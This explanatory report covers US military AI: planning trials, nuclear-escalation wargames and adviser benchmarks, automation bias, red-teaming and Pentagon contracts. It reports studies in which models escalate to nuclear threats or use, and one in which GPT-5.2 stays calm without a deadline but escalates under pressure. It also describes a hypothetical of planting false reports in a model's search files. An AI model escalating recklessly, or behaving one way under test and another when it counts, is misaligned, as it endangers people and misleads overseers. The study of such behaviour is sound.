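In DASH 3, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. The crews took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 per cent of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

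This comparison overstates the software's advantage, and Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, an hour to solve them and a stressful setting. Most participants knew air operations, but some of the problems involved ships or electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, and the people forgot parts of them. The company that scored 97 per cent had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this work as the data changed.

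The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent seems to describe the human crews as a group. Henley gives no scores for the other six tools. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains what counted as a viable plan or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. This gap is significant because the general's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 involved a mistake about cloud.

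Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", which is a good start if a planner has time to work out what is missing.

The Air Force did not name the companies or their models, so nobody can use DASH 3 to compare ChatGPT with Claude or to say how either would have scored. The test is decent evidence that software can propose sound plans very quickly when it has clean data.

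Later trials have been more ambitious, but the public accounts contain fewer numbers. In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies so that one program's output fed the next. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now finish five or six assignments in the time one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also had another week of practice (Henley, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and described only "initial trends".

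The next trial took place in July, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). The trial's designers changed the rules of engagement partway through and scored each run in real time. The article quotes officials who were pleased with the results, but it doesn't report any times or the share of plans that were usable.

### Models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

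Experts can usually agree that an infrared weapon is a poor choice under cloud, but they agree much less about whether a country should threaten war. Researchers have mostly used games to study how models handle that question.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices considerably. The models in both studies are long out of date.

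*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Payne, of King's College London, had them play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

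The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a score that the models could not see. Payne measured escalation by the highest score a player reached. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each of four levels.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic strike (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
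|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of 21 games (95 per cent). Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count covers every action scoring 450 or more, including threatening a strategic strike without firing anything. Some of the 20 games may therefore have contained such a threat but no nuclear explosion.

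All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game randomly raised its choice to a higher level to simulate an accident. No model picked any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The rules encouraged this behaviour. After each turn, the side that had acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it had been, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Some of the instructions also encouraged aggression, such as a warning to the aggressor that "this opportunity may not come again".

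In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint, rarely reaching the tactical level, and lost every time it faced another model. In games with a deadline, it always reached that level and won 75 per cent of the time. Payne suspects that training had made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

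Even so, the rules do not fully explain the results. In a crisis over an alliance, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing ground. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario and reached the threat of a strategic strike within 16 turns.

Payne's 95 per cent figure is a poor predictor of what a model would do in a real crisis, especially as no humans played the game for comparison. Military officers might also fire missiles in a game if that was how to win. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more useful to a military buyer, because it suggests that a model can pass a test in calm conditions and behave quite differently in an urgent one.

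Wording also affects the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame greatly reduced escalation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. It's encouraging that users can make a model more cautious so easily, but a careless or determined user could presumably make it less cautious.

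### Models as advisers

One objection to these games is that they have the model act as head of state, a role no military has given one. Military staff ask a model for a summary or a list of options, and a person decides. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting models make nuclear decisions. A model told to play an embattled Cold War premier may also be writing what suits the character, as a novelist would.

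*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the best test of this objection. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a real country in scenarios written by two international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were to do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the options and asked every question five times. Across all the variations and further scenarios on subjects such as arms control, they collected about 380,000 answers.

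As advisers, the models hardly ever recommended using nuclear weapons. The share was below 2 per cent of answers on escalation for every model, and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recommended nuclear threats more often. The combined share for nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so newer models do not fully explain the difference between them. Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between two players. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half of all games would include it. The gap between half and 95 per cent is still wide, and the role, the rules and the deadlines are the likely reasons for it.

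So the objection is a strong one against the frequencies in Payne's games, but it applies much less to the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found in the models' advice. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. Two officers on the same staff could ask the same model the same question, and it might advise only one of them to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

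Consistent models are not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than alarming language did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was clear for only three models. Some of the variation between countries may be sensible, because their nuclear doctrines differ. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

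Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with those of the models, so they could not say whether 8 or 23 per cent was too high. The multiple-choice format also left out much of what a real adviser would suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers on escalation, often to combine options or attach conditions.

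Recommending a threat is also quite different from summarising, the most common military use. The main danger in a summary is what the model leaves out. Jensen and colleagues list the effect of models on people's actual decisions as a subject for future research.

### How people respond to the advice

A person who checks a model's advice can go wrong by trusting it too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or by rejecting good advice because a machine gave it, which they call algorithm aversion. The War Zone mentions a pilot in a Pentagon research trial who switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it was dangerous. Aversion can also lead to deaths, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz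 and Samotin, 2026).

Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task earlier. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

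This is good news for the Army, and the researchers think military education may be part of the reason. But they call their findings limited. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, which typically took 12 minutes and earned a small course bonus. The academy's theme that year was "The Human and the Machine", so these cadets had probably thought about the subject more than most officers have. They also answered without the fatigue, danger or long series of targets that officers can face in combat.

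Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a planning tool is right 97 times out of 100, the officer checking it gets little practice at finding mistakes and has good reason to expect the next plan to be fine.

Trust in the tools grew during DASH 3. Nguyen began as a sceptic but came to find them helpful, partly because their imperfect plans were a good starting point. This trust is healthy if it depends on the quality of the plans, but the published results do not include how often crews accepted a bad plan or rejected a good one. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting commanders comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is easier to achieve than good judgement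 about when to reject a plan, and the Air Force would need to measure the two separately.

### Red teams and the testing office

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In January 2025 the CDAO announced the results of a red-teaming exercise in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot, and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

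The exercise shows that specialists can find many problems when asked to look. The total is hard to interpret because a list of 800 findings can mix trivial faults with dangerous ones, and it is not an error rate. The result also cannot be generalised to targeting. The Department has published nothing comparable about the models on its classified networks.

The Department's testing requirements depend on how it classifies the software. A 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing of systems that can select and attack targets. A language model that drafts options for an officer is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it, even if the officer approves nearly everything it proposes. Formal acquisition programmes also face stricter testing than prototypes.

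The Pentagon's operational test office is supposed to provide an independent check. It oversees the services' tests of major systems under realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that reportedly cut its staff by about half, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. The cut came just as the services began buying software that is unusually difficult to test, though losing duplicated work would not in itself make the office less effective.

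Hegseth has put speed first with his 30-day target for new models. The officers running DASH also value speed, but they are more cautious about what they have built. Major General Claude said that two weeks was "just not enough time to build in the checks and balances", and expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. Jensen and colleagues want independent tests of each system as the military sets it up, because instructions, documents and tools can change how a model behaves.

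Some of that testing could fit into 30 days. A computer can put the same question to a new model hundreds of times, with and without a deadline, and count how often the answer changes. Trials with officers take longer, because someone has to recruit the crews, write realistic problems and judge the plans without knowing who or what produced them. These trials would show whether people catch a model's mistakes, but a test office with half the staff can oversee fewer trials.

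## Which companies supply the US military, and what the work is worth

Four developers won prototype agreements with the Defense Department in July 2025, and in May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Some of the eight are better known for data centres or chips than for models. To use a model, officers also need computers to run it and software to connect it to military data. The Department has not published tests comparing its suppliers' models, so outsiders cannot judge whether it buys the best ones.

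### From the chip to the user

Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI train the models. Cloud hosts, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, run them in government-approved data centres. Nvidia makes many of the chips in those data centres. Integrators such as Palantir and Ask Sage build the models into software for military staff.

When an analyst used Claude through Palantir in 2025, Palantir's software found the relevant records and passed them to the model, which ran on Amazon's cloud. The Department paid Palantir, which presumably paid Anthropic and Amazon out of that money. The companies have not published how they divide it, so it is hard to tell from the size of a military software contract how much the model's developer earns.

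Many of these companies also do more than one job. Google trains Gemini and runs a cloud, so it competes with OpenAI on models and with Amazon on cloud services. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and the government approved that service for the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its own defence agreement in June 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). A defence office could in principle get an OpenAI model from either company. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which also launches military satellites.

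Some companies have also invested in the developers they compete with. Amazon has its own Nova models, but it hosts Claude and has invested in Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic too, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that all three also supply the military. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in February 2026, it threatened these companies' investments, yet it had signed agreements with all three by May. Palantir had been selling Claude to the government for over a year, and Hornstein, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the Pentagon's decision could force Palantir to cut ties with Anthropic.

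### The prototype agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's agreement had begun a month earlier. The companies were to develop agents for intelligence, combat and office work, according to CDAO (2025). The agreements were for building and testing, and none gave the whole Department a licence to use a company's models.

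xAI was the least obvious choice. An update to its Grok model had recently produced racist and antisemitic comments, and in one of them the model called itself "MechaHitler". President Trump had also threatened to cancel government contracts held by the companies of Elon Musk, who owned xAI. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that xAI announced a government version of Grok after the award. The CDAO did not explain how it had weighed the model's behaviour, and it gave xAI the same ceiling as the other three.

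### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

The Department of War first announced agreements with seven companies on 1 May 2026: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, so news reports from that day give different totals. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists all eight. They are to supply AI for Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, still counted eight companies in a July letter to Hegseth.

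At the time of the May announcement, some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Department did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay. OpenAI and xAI had already reached agreements for classified work in February, so their inclusion in the announcement was only partly new.

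A model can come into use months after the agreement to supply it is signed. The Department announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, and staff got it almost seven months later. The table therefore lists agreements and use separately.

| Supplier | Product | Network | Agreement | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude and Claude Gov | Secret; reportedly top secret | Through Palantir, November 2024 | Since 2024; the Department had moved about 90% of classified work to other suppliers by September 2026 |
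| Google | Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil (Level 5) | Announced 9 December 2025 | Since 9 December 2025 |
| Google | Not specified | Levels 6 and 7 | Announced 1 May 2026 | None confirmed |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil (Level 5) | Announced 9 February 2026 | Since 31 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Classified | 27 February 2026; announced again 1 May | In Maven by September 2026 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok for Government | GenAI.mil (Level 5) | Planned by December 2025 | Since 31 August 2026 |
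| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok | Classified | Reported 23 February 2026; announced again 1 May | In Maven by September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Not specified | Levels 6 and 7 | Announced 1 May 2026 | None confirmed, though its OpenAI service had approval by mid-2025 |
| Amazon Web Services | Not specified | Levels 6 and 7 | Announced 1 May 2026 | Hosted Claude for Palantir from November 2024 |
| Oracle | Not specified | Levels 6 and 7 | Announced 1 May 2026 | None confirmed |
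| Nvidia | Not specified | Levels 6 and 7 | Announced 1 May 2026 | None confirmed |
| Reflection AI | Not specified | Levels 6 and 7 | Announced 1 May 2026 | None confirmed |
| Palantir | Maven Smart System | Classified | Contract of May 2024 | More than 100,000 users by September 2026 |

"None confirmed" does not mean that nobody uses the product, since the Department seldom names the software on its classified networks.

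When the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, Stanley said that existing partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". But the office now publishes less about who runs them. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found that the office's website listed only Stanley and his deputy. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven programme, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who did.

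### Why the Pentagon wants several suppliers

On the day of the May announcement, Emil Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In September he said the lead among developers can change every month.

That is a sensible reason to have alternatives, but the Department had already signed up four developers in July 2025 and still came to depend on Claude, because Claude was the model Palantir had installed in its classified software. An agreement with a rival gives little protection until the rival's model has passed its tests and people can use it. Vincent reported that, according to Michael, the Department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other suppliers by 10 September 2026, more than six months after the break with Anthropic. Michael told reporters he expected to finish that month.

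Michael's description of a Pentagon "solely reliant on one model" is more accurate for Maven, where a failure would have mattered most, than for the whole Department. Other companies' models became available on the Army's secret network through CamoGPT in 2024, and Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models had approval for top secret work.

The eight companies give the Department fewer than eight alternatives to Claude. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have well-known frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are mainly useful for hosting models, and if OpenAI's latest model had a serious flaw, the copy on Microsoft's cloud would have it too. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia make their own models, but the Department did not say whether it planned to use them.

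Adding developers does not reduce the Department's dependence on its other suppliers. Every model in Maven reaches its users through Palantir, so replacing Claude with ChatGPT leaves the Department just as reliant on Palantir. Making Maven a programme of record will probably make Palantir harder to replace. In May, the Department promised to build systems that prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier that is too difficult or expensive to leave. So far, its policy has done more to prevent dependence on developers than on integrators such as Palantir.

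Warren suspected another motive. Her letter cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the Pentagon's terms. That motive is compatible with Michael's explanation, because a buyer with alternatives is safer if one supplier fails and can also bargain harder with all of them. Warren asked how the Department chose the eight companies, how it decides which model to use for a task, and what tests it runs to compare them. The last question is the most important for Michael's argument, because having several models is much more useful if staff know which one is best at what.

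### What the prototype agreements are worth

A ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement, and it may spend less. Spread over two years, a $200 million ceiling allows at most $100 million a year on average. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, so even $100 million a year would be about 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

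The percentage was higher when OpenAI won the award in June 2025. The company claimed annual revenue of $10 billion at the time, and Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) put the full ceiling at 2 per cent of that. At $100 million a year, the award would have equalled 1 per cent. OpenAI's revenue has since grown fivefold, while the ceiling has stayed the same.

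The Department obligated only $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, about 1 per cent of the ceiling. Obligated money is money the government has made a legally binding commitment to spend. HigherGov, a company that republishes federal contract data, still showed a total of $2.0 million in a record last changed on 31 March 2026, although an amendment had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. OpenAI takes in that amount about every 21 minutes at $50 billion a year. HigherGov's record for Google in August 2025 also showed $1,999,998 obligated, with an end date of July 2027.

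These records are probably incomplete. Contract documents obtained by The Intercept show that the Department added work to the agreements after they began, but the government blacked out the descriptions. OpenAI signed amendments in February, yet the March record shows no new money for that work. The Department may have paid for it from another budget, or the payments may be secret. OpenAI therefore stood to earn at least the $2 million, and the $200 million is only a limit.

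Palantir's military contracts are much larger than any developer's. In May 2024 the Department gave it a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The new ceiling averages roughly $255 million a year, two and a half times the most a developer could earn from its prototype agreement. The Army also signed an agreement with Palantir in 2025 worth up to $10 billion over a decade, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026).

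Palantir also depends far more on the government than OpenAI does. US government contracts brought in about 42 per cent of its nearly $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, Hornstein reported, which is almost $1.9 billion. Losing those contracts would make Palantir a very different company, whereas losing its prototype agreement would do little damage to OpenAI's finances.

### Spending outside the ceilings

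Developers also receive military money outside the prototype agreements. In October 2025 US Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov lists it as worth $3.5 million, all of it obligated, which is more than the public record showed as obligated under the $200 million prototype agreement.

Other payments go through integrators. When the CDAO announced the prototype agreements, it said that staff could also use the latest models through Ask Sage, Maven and the Department's data analysis platform, Advana. The cost of those models is included in other companies' contracts.

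Anthropic's lawsuit gives the best indication of what military work is worth in total to one developer. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court in March 2026 that the company would immediately lose more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. Its prototype agreement could have paid only $100 million a year, so the estimate must have included other sales. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from the Department's work alone were at risk. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists these and other estimates from the court filings.

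Anthropic was asking the court to act quickly, so it had a reason to describe its losses as large and immediate, and the "expected" contracts might never have arrived. But executives gave these estimates in sworn evidence, and the estimates are more informative than a contract ceiling.

### What else a defence customer brings

Developers want the prototype agreements, despite their low value, largely because other sales depend on being an acceptable military supplier. A defence contractor that writes software with Claude may drop it altogether if it can't use Claude on military projects, because running two sets of tools is expensive. Rao warned that Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Department.

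The damage could also spread to customers with no connection to defence. Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, told the court that a partner had switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. That loss is as large as one year's share of the prototype agreement's ceiling. Smith also said that talks with financial companies worth about $180 million had run into trouble, and that more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

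Estimates of how much Anthropic could lose vary widely. Rao said that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it stood to lose tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. According to Fortune (2026), losing the $200 million agreement was not a serious setback for a company expecting at least $18 billion in revenue that year, and the wider effect on its business was the main concern.

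Anthropic's revenue nevertheless passed $30 billion after the designation, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. It might have grown faster without the dispute, so this doesn't prove Rao wrong. But a developer with enough commercial customers can evidently survive losing the Pentagon as a customer.

Approval for defence work can also help with sales to civilian agencies. Anthropic received its approvals for controlled unclassified data in June 2025, and in August it announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. The company told the court that its annual recurring revenue from the public sector had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. It expected this revenue to exceed $500 million a year in 2026 and reach several billion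 within five years.

Developers have been willing to earn almost nothing at first to win these customers. xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency, according to GSA (2025). That price can't cover the cost of running the model, but staff who get used to Grok may be reluctant to switch later, when xAI can charge more. OpenAI has since agreed to discounted prices based on how much agencies use (GSA calls this "consumption-based" access). OpenAI says more than one million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. If each of them brought in $10 a month, OpenAI would earn $120 million a year, more than the military ceiling allows in an average year.

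A defence customer also provides information. The Intercept reported that under the 2025 agreements, all four developers could receive test data for military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and the Department's plans for adopting AI. A developer that knows what the military wants to do in two years can start building the tools for it before a competitor hears of it. Anthropic said it would adapt its prototypes using the Department's data and exchange information about how they performed.

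The developers also gained some influence over the Department. They agreed to comment on its AI strategy, take part in simulated crises with its staff and forecast the risks of coming models. The Department has good reason to ask for this help, because few people outside these companies know what the next models will be able to do. Khlaaf told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and she wanted independent assessments. A company that advises on the strategy may also recommend the kind of AI it sells, even if its advice is honest.

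### Open-weight models and smaller companies

Michael described suppliers of open models, also called open-source or open-weight, as "a new effort" for the Department, though CamoGPT was already running such models in 2024. The Pentagon's agreements for classified work with companies that favour open models were new in May 2026.

Open models appeal to militaries because they offer control. A military can keep a copy for as long as it likes and train it further without the developer's help. But somebody has to do the training, and EdgeRunner's trouble in reducing refusals shows that it can be difficult. The developer usually earns nothing from the download and has to sell hosting, support or custom versions. Nvidia is better placed because it can sell chips to run almost anyone's model, which may be one reason it publishes open models and has backed Reflection AI.

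Reflection is the most surprising of the eight companies on the list. It raised $2 billion in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), but Warren pointed out in July 2026 that it had yet to release a model to the public and asked what criteria the Department had used. Officials may have seen unreleased work, or they may have wanted an American open-model company on the list early and expected it to release a model later.

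Smaller companies compete mainly by fitting AI to a particular military job. *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Air, a software company, won a contract in October 2026 worth up to $200 million over five years. Its software tracks readiness (broadly, whether units have the people and working equipment they need) and will support the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme. The contract has the same ceiling as OpenAI's. That averages only $40 million a year, but it could pay for much of a small company's work.

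These companies often rely on the large developers for their models. Ask Sage and EdgeRunner, for example, both build on other companies' models. If a developer started offering the same service, such a company would be competing with its own supplier. The company would still have some advantages, including security approvals, knowledge of one branch's paperwork and staff who have worked in the military. It can also switch models if it has not built too much around one developer's tools.

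## What the contracts allow and forbid

The prototype agreements of July 2025 require developers to provide much more than a copy of their models. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers covering the Defense Department's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. The agreements' stated aim is to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which could describe almost anything the armed forces do with software.

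### Shared data, exercises and forecasts

All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The Department may give a developer "benchmarks datasets", meaning collections of test problems with known answers. If the Army handed over 500 old requests for spare parts, along with experienced supply officers' decisions on them, the developer could test a new model on them and fix its worst faults before delivery. That would partly make up for how little a developer learns from classified networks. But if the developer also trained the model on those 500 requests, its score would rise without the model getting any better at handling new requests. The Department therefore needs a second set of problems that no developer has seen.

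Sharing military data also raises a question of ownership, namely whether the developer may sell a model improved by that data to other customers. Trope notes that the Department issued guidance in August 2025 on securing the intellectual property rights it needs to maintain and upgrade AI systems.

The Department can brief developers on its missions and the threats it faces. In return, the developers brief officials on how well their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Google also agreed to report on how America's adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified meetings, and to hold seminars on "responsible AI".

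Engineers and policy staff from all four companies are to join tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented situation. An exercise might begin with an enemy planting false reports in the files that a model searches. This would show officers how badly such reports distort the model's answers, and engineers how little time officers have to check them.

The developers must also forecast the risks of future models, so that the Department can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, who sees a conflict of interest in the arrangement, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence. She said they focus on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The Department could test this objection by recording each forecast and scoring its accuracy a year later.

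The agreements list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies will refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks such terms cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI say they have placed on military use. The phrase could include weapons, but it is weak evidence by itself because it also covers driverless supply trucks and drones that only take photographs.

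### What the government has withheld

The government blacked out many passages, including the descriptions of work it added later, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It hid all the text of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks. By September, it had not produced the final version of the disputed document containing a request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates".

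The papers released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This does not show that those companies agreed to less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

It took a lawsuit to obtain even these partial terms. Prototype agreements free the Department from many procurement rules, partly to attract companies new to defence, according to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI*. They also fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that this exempts them from disclosure on the government's public spending website.

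### "Any lawful use"

In the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every Department contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The order applies to integrators as well as developers, so it also covers the limits that Anthropic had written into its terms for military suppliers. Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also rejected ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the CDAO 90 days to devise objectivity tests for choosing models.

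The District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Department had asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, before the order, when they were discussing GenAI.mil.

An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's own list of forbidden uses, so the law is the only limit left. In practice, the Department's lawyers decide what the law permits. A court might later disagree, but only if somebody brings a case, and people seldom learn that a classified search has found information about them.

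The clause's effect depends on its exact wording, and the Department had not released its standard clause when a legal analysis on LexBlog examined the order. A clause could permit every lawful use while leaving the developer free to train some refusals into the model, or it could oblige the developer to supply a model that carries out every lawful request. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared about the phrase because they believed that accepting it would make it illegal to build safeguards that deliberately refuse lawful requests. Thezvi did not vouch for that theory.

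### The four developers' terms

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions for the military but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, much as a manufacturer might warn how much weight a crane can lift. On surveillance, it argued instead that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". That is a judgement about what the law ought to cover, and a developer has no special authority to make it. Anthropic also gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

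OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and negotiated some limits, which it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It also asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Much less is public about xAI and Google. xAI agreed to "lawful" use, and The Information reported that Google had struck a similar deal, according to TechYes' *AI vs the Pentagon killer robots mass surveillance and red lines* (2026).

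| Developer | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | How the developer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms in January 2026) | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | It cannot see prompts or block them |
| OpenAI (27 February 2026, with additions of 2 March) | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | Filters and cleared staff, according to OpenAI |
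| xAI | "Lawful" use; any further limits unknown | "Lawful" use; any further limits unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Reportedly similar to xAI and OpenAI | Reportedly similar to xAI and OpenAI | Unknown |

### How firm OpenAI's limits are

OpenAI describes its "red lines" without qualification: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract wording is more complicated, and the terms vary greatly in strength.

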